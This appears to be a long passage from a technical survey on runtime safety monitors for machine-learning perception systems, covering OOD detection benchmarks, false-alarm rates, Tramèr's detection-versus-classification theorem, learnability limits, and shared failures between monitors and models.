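| Lightest fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Heaviest fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Heaviest noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

In the heaviest fog, the OOD monitor rejected about 95 per cent of the images, and the detector was right on about 70 per cent of those. The monitor does not measure how accurate the detector is in fog.

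Under the heaviest noise, the OOD monitor stopped every error by rejecting every image, as it did in five of the fifteen tests. That is the right response when the detector is wrong four times out of five, but a program that always raised an alarm would have scored the same. Under medium-strength frosted blur, however, the monitor rejected 19 per cent of the images, the same share as without any blur, although the detector's error rate had almost doubled. This kind of blur probably changes the measured image properties too little to cause an alarm.

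The OMS monitor did worse than chance under the heaviest noise. It rejected nearly half of the images that the detector got right but only about one in seventeen of those the detector got wrong. This is probably because the noise made the detector miss the runway altogether, and the OMS monitor checks only the runways that the detector reports. Dario and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that disturbances which degrade a model also degrade monitors that depend on it. They therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and leaving the finer decisions to the OMS monitor.

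They also argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for corrupted images because such images are rare. The figures support this, since wrongly rejecting images with the heaviest fog would lose less than 1 per cent of all outputs if 1 image in 100 had such fog. The OOD monitor already loses 15 per cent of outputs on images without added corruption, which is the harder problem.

### From single images to accidents

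Good results on single images can be misleading, because an alarm also affects what the system does next. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing parts of the image. The monitor raised an alarm if the contrast was too low or an object appeared too suddenly, and every alarm stopped the car.

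The monitor did well when scored on individual images, with a safety gain of 18.7 per cent, a residual hazard of 6.0 and an availability cost of 6.5. Guerin and colleagues then compared whole runs with and without the monitor. Without it, 15 per cent of the runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented only half of these accidents and reduced the car's availability, measured by how long the car kept moving, by 80 per cent.

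The loss of availability grew so much because one false alarm ended the run. If each image had an independent 6.5 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, the car would have only about a 3 per cent chance of getting through 50 images without one. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, so this is only a rough illustration. A milder fallback, such as slowing down until the next few images are clear, would presumably reduce availability less.

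A false alarm can also reduce safety. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing spot, and a monitor checked each candidate. The monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when judged by the unsafe spots it rejected, but only about a third when judged by where the drone came down. If the monitor wrongly rejected the good spots, the drone had to stop its motors and open a parachute wherever it was, possibly above a road.

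The simple formulas also count every error equally. Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking a stop sign for a 30 speed limit is worse than mistaking a 30 limit for a 20. The general form of the three measures therefore compares the expected harm and progress with and without the monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies these measures this way to a monitor that should intervene only when a misperception is hazardous. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, also recommends judging a monitor within the system it protects. Such an evaluation requires a simulator or a detailed hazard analysis, which is probably why most papers report results for single images.

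### What a perfect outlier detector would miss

Most research on monitors measures how well they recognise outliers, assuming that the model is reliable on everything else. Guérin and colleagues tested this assumption in 54 scenarios, using three collections of images, two types of network and nine sets of outliers per collection. Three sets contained unfamiliar classes, three contained images with altered brightness, blur or large pixels, and three contained adversarial examples.

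The researchers knew which images were outliers, so they could simulate a perfect detector that rejected all of them and nothing else. They then counted how many of the network's errors it caught. With unfamiliar classes, it missed more than 7 per cent of the errors in most scenarios. With altered images and adversarial examples, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

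A perfect outlier detector still misses a classifier's errors on ordinary images, and these make up a larger share of all errors when outliers are rarer. Suppose a classifier with 93.7 per cent accuracy on ordinary images receives 10,000 of them and 10,000 images of unfamiliar classes. It makes 630 errors on the ordinary images and is wrong on all the unfamiliar ones, so the detector misses about 6 per cent of the errors. If there are only 100 unfamiliar images, the detector misses 630 of 730 errors, or 86 per cent.

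Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and a box abstraction. The ranking depended on whether they scored the monitors on catching outliers or on catching errors. The box abstraction caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching outliers. A developer who chose a monitor by its outlier score could therefore pick the wrong one.

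In a separate test, they fitted a simple version of the box abstraction only to training images that the network had classified correctly. On average it caught 77 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent when they used all the training images. In both cases, about 68 per cent of its alarms were justified. These figures come from test sets full of outliers, so they would probably be lower in ordinary use.

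Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers don't need to use outlier detection as a substitute for error detection, because they have labelled test data and can count a model's errors directly.

### False alarms when outliers are rare

If outliers are rare, most alarms will be false even when the monitor is accurate. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is an outlier, and a monitor raises an alarm for 95 per cent of outliers and 5 per cent of ordinary inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are outliers, and 95 of them cause alarms. The other 99,900 inputs cause 4,995 false alarms. So 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9 per cent, are genuine.

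In general, if π is the share of outliers, t the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)a).

Detecting more outliers would barely raise the share of alarms that are genuine, which would be only 2 per cent even with perfect detection. To make about half of the alarms genuine, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that small changes in that rate matter too. A rise from 5 to 6 per cent would add 999 false alarms here, more than ten times the number of genuine ones. The paper shows that such a rise can happen just because some known classes become more common, since the false-alarm rate differs from class to class.

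Tests often include many outliers, which hides this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues used one outlier for every five ordinary examples, a ratio at which 79 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be genuine. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a real detector for which an average of 95.5 per cent of alarms were correct on two datasets where targets were common. On a third dataset, where targets made up 10.5 per cent of the data, only 18.3 per cent of its alarms were correct. The formula had predicted 17.7 per cent.

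The share of outliers can also change which detector is better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares ways of detecting AI-generated images. If 1 per cent of images were AI-generated, 87 per cent of the alarms from a combination of detectors would be false, compared with 43 per cent from a single detector whose false-alarm rate was about nine times lower.

A monitor whose alarms are mostly false may still be worth having if errors are harmful enough. Suppose 1.9 per cent of alarms are genuine, and the model is wrong on every outlier and right on everything else. Under Chow's rule, rejecting a flagged input is then better when an error is more than about 54 times as bad as a rejection. A collision is easily that much worse than a brief slowdown, but misfiling a photograph is probably not that much worse than rejecting it. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates monitors for robots in simulation,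 applies a similar test to each pair of monitor and intervention. Even a timely alarm is useful only if acting on it is worthwhile, given how common failures are and how bad each outcome is.

The calculation is slightly too pessimistic in counting every alarm on an ordinary input as false. A model also makes errors on ordinary inputs, and some of these alarms will stop those errors.

### Scores on outlier-detection benchmarks

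Papers on outlier detection usually report AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random outlier as more unusual than a random ordinary input. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at any threshold developers would want to use. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019) tested a softmax-confidence monitor on equal numbers of ordinary images and outliers. Its AUROC was 85.7 per cent, but at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent it caught only 28 per cent of the outliers. It had to reject more than three quarters of all the images to bring accuracy on the accepted ones back to the classifier's normal level. Some of the supposed outliers showed animals and vehicles of kinds the classifier knew, so the test was somewhat unfair to the monitor.

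In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (September 2026) avoid such mix-ups by checking every outlier in their benchmark. They started with ImageNet test photographs that a later review had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators examined 2,597 of them, using image searches and comparisons with similar classes, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. More than half of the 655 show close relatives of a known class.

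Rozumnyi and colleagues then tested 21 detectors on each of eight image classifiers. They set each threshold to accept 95 per cent of ordinary images and measured the share of outliers that got through. Researchers call this figure FPR@95, but some use the same name for the share of ordinary images rejected when the detector catches 95 per cent of outliers. The best combination of detector and classifier let through 64.4 per cent of the outliers. They also tested models that match images to text, and no combination let through less than 51 per cent. At this threshold, if 1 input in 1,000 were such an outlier, fewer than 1 per cent of even the best detector's alarms would be genuine.

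The benchmark is good evidence that current detectors miss most outliers that closely resemble known classes. Each miss is also a model error, since no class fits the image. But the images are unusually hard, because each had already fooled the people who labelled ImageNet. For the classifier that was strongest of the eight on common benchmarks, the share of outliers that got through was 3.8 times as high on this benchmark as on NINCO, an earlier set also checked by hand. Developers therefore cannot use the scores to estimate what share of outliers a monitor would catch in actual use.

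The scores also leave out the classifier's errors on ordinary images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports that a standard ResNet-50 network misclassifies about 24 per cent of ImageNet's test images. At that rate, it would make more than 11,000 errors on the 48,365 ordinary images in the new benchmark, far more than the 655 outliers could cause. Yet the benchmark penalises a detector for rejecting one of those misclassified images. To address this, the paper also reports how well each detector separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones on ordinary images.

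A detector that ranks high on one benchmark may not rank high on another. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors with 56 differently trained versions of the same network and found that none was always best. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compares detectors in seventeen domains. Mahalanobis distance had the best average but failed badly on ImageNet. NegLabel, which compares images with words for unrelated things, had the best worst-case result but still did badly on CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. The paper also reports finding a copy of an ImageNet test image among the supposed distant outliers of a widely used benchmark.

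Developers often tune a detector on sample outliers, and its performance can vary considerably with the samples they choose, as Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*. They propose a way to tune detectors without such samples, but it still gives no assurance about unseen outliers. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) explains that developers can guarantee a limit on false alarms using ordinary data alone, but cannot guarantee a detection rate without knowing something about the outliers that may come.

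## Is detecting a bad input easier than handling it?

Detecting a bad input is easier than handling it when the input has no right answer or is plainly abnormal, such as the black image from a dead camera. The advantage is much smaller for adversarial examples. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with unlimited computing time could turn a detector that withstands changes of a given size into a classifier that withstands changes half as large. Other proofs show that no algorithm can learn to detect every kind of outlier from ordinary examples alone, so every detector relies on an assumption about how outliers differ from ordinary inputs.

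### Correcting the flagged answers

Suppose a model classifies signs as stop signs or speed limits, and a monitor flags every wrong answer and no right ones. If the system switches to the other class whenever the monitor raises an alarm, it will always be right. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) notes the extreme case, in which a classifier that is always wrong becomes perfect once someone swaps its labels. In a two-class task, building a perfect error detector is therefore at least as hard as building a perfect classifier.

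With an imperfect monitor, switching every flagged answer corrects the errors the monitor caught but turns each false alarm into a new error. The error rate changes from

safety gain + residual hazard to availability cost + residual hazard,

so switching helps only if the safety gain is larger than the availability cost, which means that more than half of the alarms are genuine. Take a model that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs and a monitor that catches six in ten of its errors. If the availability cost is 3 per cent, switching lowers the error rate to 7 per cent. If the cost is 9 per cent, switching raises the error rate to 13 per cent, though the monitor may still be useful for triggering a fallback. It also follows that if a two-class model already makes the best possible use of its input, no monitor that sees only the same input can have mostly genuine alarms.

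The argument weakens with more classes, because an alarm rules out only one of them. If a ten-class model is 90 per cent accurate and a perfect monitor flags its errors, guessing at random among the other nine classes raises accuracy only to about 91 per cent. With 1,000 classes, the gain is about 0.01 percentage points. The model's second choice would usually be a better guess, but it could still be wrong.

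The argument is somewhat stronger if the monitor can judge any proposed answer, not just the model's own. The system can then propose each class in turn until the monitor accepts one, which takes at most ten attempts with ten classes. But if the answer is a box around a runway and each of its four coordinates has 1,000 possible values, there are a trillion boxes to try. So checking an answer can be much easier in practice than finding one, even when a perfect checker would in principle be enough to find it.

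None of this helps when a sign is outside the model's classes, because the system then has no correct class to switch to.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr's theorem applies to any number of classes. His detector is a classifier with one additional output, "reject". Let x be an ordinary input with the right label y, let x̂ be an altered version of it, and let d(x, x̂) measure the size of the change. Then:

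- A classifier is robust on x at distance ε if it gives the label y to every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, including x itself.
- A detector is robust on x at distance ε if it gives the label y to x itself, and either gives y to or rejects every other x̂ within that distance.

Robust accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs on which the system is robust. The detector has to label the ordinary input itself correctly, so it cannot score well by rejecting everything.

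The theorem states that a detector with a given robust accuracy at distance ε yields a classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at distance ε/2. The classifier works as follows on an input x̂ that an attacker may have altered:

1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns it.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that input.
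3. If there is no such input, the classifier picks a label at random.

To see why this works, take an x on which the detector is robust at distance ε, and suppose the attacker has moved it by at most ε/2. If the detector labels x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search may come across some other accepted input x′ first. But by the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

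d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is also within ε of x, where the detector either gives the right label or rejects the input. Since it accepted x′, the label it gave is right.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The receiver can detect one or two wrong digits, because it takes three wrong digits to turn one codeword into the other. But it can correct only one wrong digit by choosing the nearest codeword. If 000 arrives as 001, the receiver correctly chooses 000, but if it arrives as 011, the receiver chooses 111.

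The classifier needs no more training data than the detector, but its search is far too slow to be practical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can move by up to 4 levels in either direction, the number of images to search has more than 2,900 digits. A search guided by gradients would be faster but could miss the inputs the detector accepts.

### From a robust classifier to a robust detector

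Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at distance ε. The detector uses the classifier to label an input x̂, then searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Suppose an attacker made x̂ by changing x by up to ε. At least for the usual measures of change in an image, some input lies within ε/2 of both x and x̂. The classifier labels that input correctly because it is close enough to x. So if the classifier mislabels x̂, the search finds a different label and the detector rejects x̂.

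The detector also rejects any unaltered input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. A detector built from the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench would withstand changes of 16/255 instead of 8/255, but its clean accuracy would be at most 73.71 per cent, down from the classifier's 93.68. It would reject about a fifth of all unaltered images even though the classifier labels them correctly.

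Figures in Tramèr's paper roughly indicate how much rejection could help. The CIFAR-10 classifier he used for comparison had a robust accuracy of 85 per cent at 2/255 and 79 per cent at 4/255. A detector built from it would reach 85 per cent at 4/255, 6 points better than the classifier without rejection.

Systems with provable guarantees fit this pattern closely. One certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39 per cent at 4/255 and 33 per cent at 8/255. An efficient certified detector had 37 per cent at 8/255 and 32 per cent at 16/255. With the methods of the time, the option to reject inputs let a system withstand changes about twice as large with similar accuracy, as the theorem suggests.

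### Fourteen published detectors

Researchers can use the theorem to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a new detector had 90 per cent robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the theorem would imply a classifier with 90 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79 per cent.

The claimed result would probably still be a record. RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, so it has no score at 4/255 for its top model. That score must lie between the model's 73.71 per cent at 8/255 and its 93.68 per cent on clean images. If the model loses accuracy faster as the perturbations get larger, as Tramèr's comparison classifier did, its score at 4/255 is probably in the mid-80s or a little higher.

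Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Many of the papers did not report robust accuracy directly, so he calculated a minimum by subtracting the false-alarm rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary error rate from 100 per cent. One detector had rates of 20, 19 and 5 per cent, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56 per cent. The best classifier he knew of had a robust accuracy of 10 per cent at half that detector's distance.

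Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. The twelve included the Mahalanobis-distance detector of Kimin Lee and colleagues and detectors by Ma and Liu and by Hendrycks and Gimpel. The exceptions were by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues.

| Detector | Test and budget | Claimed accuracy with rejection (%) | Comparison classifier at half the budget (%) |
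|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2018 | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | 81 | 59 |
| Ma and Liu, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 96 | 85 |
| Ma and Liu, 2019 | ImageNet, 2/255 | 68 | 55 |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017 | ImageNet, 10/255 | 76 | 30 |
| Roth and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66 | 79 |
| Jha and colleagues, 2019 | ImageNet, 2/255 | 30 | 55 |

Some of these claims remain implausible. Ma and Liu's CIFAR-10 result implies 96 per cent robust accuracy at 2/255, more than RobustBench's top model achieves on unaltered images. Their ImageNet result implies only 68 per cent at 1/255, and Wang and colleagues' billion-parameter model has since reached 71 per cent at 4/255. The ImageNet claim would therefore no longer imply a breakthrough, but this later progress doesn't show that Ma and Liu's detector works.

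One of the 14 papers allowed such large changes to handwritten digits that an attacker could have turned most of them into different digits. No detector can withstand an attack like that, so the attack used in the test must have been too weak. Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, but attackers who adapt to a detector have often defeated it.

The theorem does not prove any of the claims false, because unlimited computing time might make robust classification much easier, in which case a good detector would imply nothing surprising. Tramèr doubts that computing time would help this much, since the main obstacle seems to be a lack of data. Adversarial training can already produce a network that classifies every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack and fails only on new images. His argument is reasonable, though he acknowledges that the question is open.

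### Inputs the theorem does not cover

The theorem covers only inputs that are close to an ordinary one. The image from a dead camera is not close to any ordinary image, and a one-line brightness check can detect it. An object of an unknown class has no correct label to recover. Heavy noise can also exceed every budget in the table. In the runway study by Dario and colleagues, noticing the heaviest noise was far easier than handling it. The detector failed on most of the images with that noise, but a simple check of image properties rejected them all.

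The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches, for a different reason. Researchers usually measure a patch by the area it covers, and this measure doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. If two small patches are in opposite corners of an image, a single patch containing both would have to cover nearly the whole image, far more than twice the area of one small patch. The proof therefore fails for patches, and Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds.

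For engineers, the theorem's most important limitation is that it ignores how much computation is needed. A car has a fraction of a second to read a sign, so a fast detector can help even if the equivalent classifier could never run. Detection could therefore still be much easier in practice. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) uses Tramèr's results to develop a practical method that combines rejection with transduction, in which the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs before it has to answer. The paper also proves that this combination reduces the number of examples needed for robust learning.

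### When no algorithm can learn to detect outliers

Tramèr's theorem assumes that a detector already exists. Other researchers have asked whether an algorithm can learn to detect outliers from ordinary examples alone. In learning theory, a task is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, gets as close as desired to the best rule in a chosen family, for every distribution under consideration. Ordinary classification is learnable if the family has a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. Neural networks generally meet this condition.

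Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that a finite VC dimension is not enough to make out-of-distribution detection learnable. One obstacle is overlap. Suppose 40 per cent of ordinary inputs look exactly like 40 per cent of outliers, and let α be the share of outliers among all inputs. If the detector accepts the ambiguous inputs, it is wrong on 0.4α of all inputs. If it rejects them, it is wrong on 0.4(1 − α). When α is 10 per cent, the error rate is 4 per cent for accepting and 36 per cent for rejecting. When α is 90 per cent, these rates are reversed. The training data contain no outliers, so an algorithm cannot learn α from them, and no algorithm can make the right choice in both cases.

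Detection can be unlearnable even when ordinary inputs and outliers don't overlap. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap may be an outlier or an ordinary input that the sample missed. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and every outlier is the same number. A perfect rule exists, since it only has to reject that number, but no one can tell from the training data which number it is. The example disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the family of candidate rules has a finite VC dimension and contains a perfect rule.

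Garov and Chaudhuri also show that an algorithm can guarantee little if it assumes only that outliers and ordinary inputs do not overlap. For any such algorithm, there is a case in which its expected error is at least α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are outliers. With 10 per cent outliers, that minimum is 9 per cent, only one percentage point below the error rate of a system that accepts everything.

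### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Detection becomes learnable if all outliers are at least a distance τ from ordinary inputs. The detector can then accept everything closer than τ to a training example, because no outlier can be that close. With enough examples, the accepted region covers nearly all ordinary inputs. The table summarises Garov and Chaudhuri's results for this and other assumptions. The last column shows whether developers could know in advance how many examples are enough.

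| Assumption | Learnable with enough examples? | Known limit on the number of examples? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Minimum distance between outliers and ordinary inputs | Yes | If ordinary inputs span a limited range |
| No overlap, and one of the two distributions varies smoothly | Yes | If ordinary inputs span a limited range |
| No overlap, and ordinary inputs form a convex region | No, with two or more dimensions | No |
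| The same, and ordinary inputs are not concentrated on a boundary | Yes | No |

If the region of ordinary inputs is convex, every point on a straight line between two ordinary inputs is also ordinary, so a detector can safely accept whatever lies between its training examples. But if nearly all ordinary inputs lie on the edge of a circle, this detector will reject most of them however many examples it has, because the straight lines between a finite number of points on the edge never reach the rest of the edge.

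Even a known limit on the number of examples needed can be too high to be useful. If ordinary inputs span ten times the minimum distance, about ten well-placed examples cover a single colour value. The number needed to cover every combination of 3,072 colour values could have more than 3,000 digits. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of that space, which is presumably why detectors need far fewer examples.

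Fang and colleagues also found that if outliers and ordinary inputs don't overlap, some neural network can learn to separate them if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible CIFAR-10 images has more than 7,000 digits, so the result gives little assurance that any training set developers could collect would be large enough.

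These results help explain why detectors do much better on distant outliers than on near ones, since distant outliers probably keep such a minimum distance. Fang and colleagues call the theory of near outliers an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties.

### Later results

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the impossibility results to AUROC, the usual benchmark score, and concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. *GradPCA* (2025) proves a simpler version, that for any detector and any ordinary distribution there are outliers on which the detector does no better than guessing. One can find them by choosing outliers from the inputs the detector accepts. The paper therefore recommends asking whether the model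 can reliably predict an input's label, much as Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch.

Developers can ease the problem by collecting unlabelled inputs from actual use, since some of these will be outliers. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes theoretical work on the effect of such data.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) treats OOD detection as learning a category from members alone, like learning what elephants are without seeing any other animal. The cautious strategy is to accept only inputs that every rule consistent with the examples accepts. The paper recounts an older theorem that shows when this works. The theorem enlarges the family of rules by adding every rule that accepts an input only when several of the original rules all accept it. A category is learnable from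 members alone if and only if this enlarged family has a finite VC dimension.

The new result shows that a learner that must choose a rule from the original family needs that family to have a finite VC dimension and a second property. For any set of examples, there must be a short list of consistent rules, and only a small share of them may accept any given input that the examples don't force the learner to accept. The learner can then pick a rule from the list at random. For some families, this random choice works but no deterministic method does.

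The older theorem helps assess box-abstraction monitors, which accept an output if the model's internal values fall within recorded ranges. The overlap of several boxes is itself a box, so the enlarged family contains nothing new. A monitor can therefore learn a single box from correct outputs alone. But if the correct outputs may form two separate boxes, the theorem rules out this guarantee, because the gap between the boxes could be anywhere and arbitrarily narrow. Developers who use several boxes are assuming that the gaps are wide enough to show up in their data.

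## How separate can the monitor be from the model?

A monitor can work from the input alone, read the model's output or internal values, or form part of the model itself. Monitors that read the model are better at catching its errors on ordinary-looking inputs, but they may also fail when the model does. Training changes the values they read, so a more accurate model is not always easier to monitor. Separate monitors are best for plainly abnormal inputs, but even complete separation does not remove the risk of shared failure. A 1986 experiment with 27 programs showed that separate systems can still fail on the same inputs.

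### Separated, dependent and integrated rejectors

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish three architectures by how data flow at run time between the predictor h, which gives answers, and the rejector r, which decides whether to withhold them. A separated rejector computes r(x) from the input x alone. A dependent rejector computes r(x, h), so it also uses the output or other properties of the predictor. In an integrated architecture, a single model either answers or rejects the input.

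A separated rejector usually comes before the predictor, as in the serial layout. It works with any predictor, so developers can add it to a model they already have. Its rejections are also easier to explain, because they depend only on the input. But the rejector has no information about the predictor's mistakes, so developers mostly use it for novelty rejection.

A dependent rejector can also catch ambiguous inputs, for example when the model divides its probability between two similar signs. How well it works depends on the measure of confidence. A measure that uses only the model's final answers works with many kinds of model but leaves out useful information. A measure designed for one kind of model is probably more effective, but developers can't transfer it to another kind.

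In an integrated architecture, training can adjust prediction and rejection to each other, as in SelectiveNet. But developers need detailed knowledge of the model and may have to design a new training algorithm. Changing the rejection rate later can require retraining the whole model.

| Architecture | What the rejector receives | What it can catch | Can developers add it to an existing model? | How developers can verify it |
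|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | The input | Mainly novel inputs | Yes, to any model | Partly on its own |
| Dependent | The model's output or internal values | Ambiguous inputs, and novel ones that change those values | Yes, if they can read the values | With each version of the model |
| Integrated | Whatever the model computes | Both, if training covered them | No, the model needs new training | Only as part of the model |

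The last column follows from what each rejector reads. Without running the model, developers can test which images a separated rejector accepts, and those results remain valid when they retrain the model. They still need the model to find out how many of its errors the rejector catches. A dependent rejector reads values from the model, so a new model can change which images the rejector accepts.

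A rejector can be separate at run time even if developers trained it to recognise the model's errors. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Asif and Minhas that trains two networks together and penalises both wrong answers and wrong rejections. At run time, the rejector receives only the input, but it can recognise inputs similar to those the predictor got wrong in training. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) also describes a monitor that takes the same inputs as the model and predicts the safety risk of the model's output.

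Such a monitor could in principle catch the ordinary sign that the European detector failed to learn. Hendrickx and colleagues found only a few separated rejectors for ambiguous inputs, probably because the rejector has to reproduce the behaviour of a predictor it can't access. The monitor may also go out of date when developers retrain the model, since the new model will make different mistakes.

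### Two meanings of "filter"

Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated rejector a filter because it screens inputs before they reach the model. Hodge and colleagues instead use "filter" for a detector inside the model, and they call a separate algorithm around the model a wrapper.

The two classifications don't match one to one. Hodge and colleagues call a network with a built-in "reject" class a filter, while Hendrickx and colleagues call it integrated. A Mahalanobis monitor, which compares the model's internal values with class averages, is a wrapper in the first scheme and dependent in the second. An autoencoder that receives only the image is also a wrapper in the first scheme, but a separated rejector in the second. Hodge and colleagues list softmax confidence under both of their headings, as a filter when they discuss the model's own uncertainty and as a wrapper when they discuss methods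 that developers apply to a finished model.

The scheme of Hendrickx and colleagues is more useful than the term "wrapper" for judging a monitor's independence, because it specifies what information passes between the monitor and the model. "Wrapper" does not show whether the monitor depends on values the model computes.

### How shared failures increase the risk

The residual hazard is the product of two probabilities:

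residual hazard = P(model fails) × P(monitor accepts, given that the model fails).

If the model fails on 2 per cent of inputs and the monitor misses 10 per cent of those failures, 2,000 errors get through in every million inputs. If the monitor shares the model's blind spots and misses 60 per cent instead, 12,000 errors get through.

The formula always holds, but developers can easily use the wrong miss rate. They may test the monitor on a set of outliers and find that it misses 10 per cent of them. That figure applies to the model's failures only if the monitor does equally well on inputs the model gets wrong. Glare across a sign, for example, may hide both the symbol the model needs and the detail that would have made the monitor raise an alarm.

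A monitor that shares the model's blind spots gains little from improvements elsewhere. Suppose it misses every failure in a shared blind spot and 10 per cent of the others. If about 56 per cent of the model's failures are in blind spots, the monitor misses 60 per cent overall. Cutting its miss rate on the other failures from 10 to 1 per cent would lower the residual hazard only from 1.2 to about 1.1 per cent.

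### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming. In this method, several people independently write their own versions of a program from one specification, and the system runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. If two versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they fail together on 1 input in a million.

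Engineers already relied on a simple form of the method in the 1980s. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. Detecting a failure was enough, because backup procedures allowed the aircraft to keep flying and land safely.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new random tests and compared the results with those of another version that had already been through several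 million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. Yet on some tests eight programs failed together. Given these failure rates, if failures were independent, the chance of this happening even once in a million tests would be less than 1 in 10 billion. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes Knight and Leveson's conclusion that their results reject the model of independent failures at the 99 per cent confidence level.

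A likely explanation is that some parts of the problem are hard for everyone. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts they had found hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. Keeping the students apart could not prevent mistakes that came from the problem itself.

The experiment is limited evidence about monitors. It involved one small program, and most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience. A version counted as failing a test if any of its 241 results was wrong, so versions that failed the same test may have made different mistakes, and comparing their results might have revealed a disagreement. A monitor also does a different task from the model, which may make their failures overlap less.

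Interest in the method has returned because language models make extra versions easy to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Versions written by the same language model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 different students.

### Shared failures in learned systems

There is less evidence on learned systems, but it also shows that a separate monitor's value depends on the model. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor that could trigger emergency action. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective. Some further training could even make the controller safer on its own but the vehicle as a whole less safe.

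For example, suppose the controller fails in 2 per cent of situations and the monitor misses 10 per cent of those failures, so 0.2 per cent of situations lead to an accident. Training then removes half of the failures, all of which the monitor would have caught. The controller now fails in 1 per cent of situations, but the monitor misses 20 per cent of those failures, so the accident rate is still 0.2 per cent. If the training also introduces a few new failures that the monitor misses, the vehicle becomes less safe even though the controller fails less often than before.

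Terrosi and colleagues call their work an initial exploration. The simulation cannot show how often this would happen on real roads, but it does establish that developers can't assume an unchanged monitor will have the same miss rate after they improve the model.

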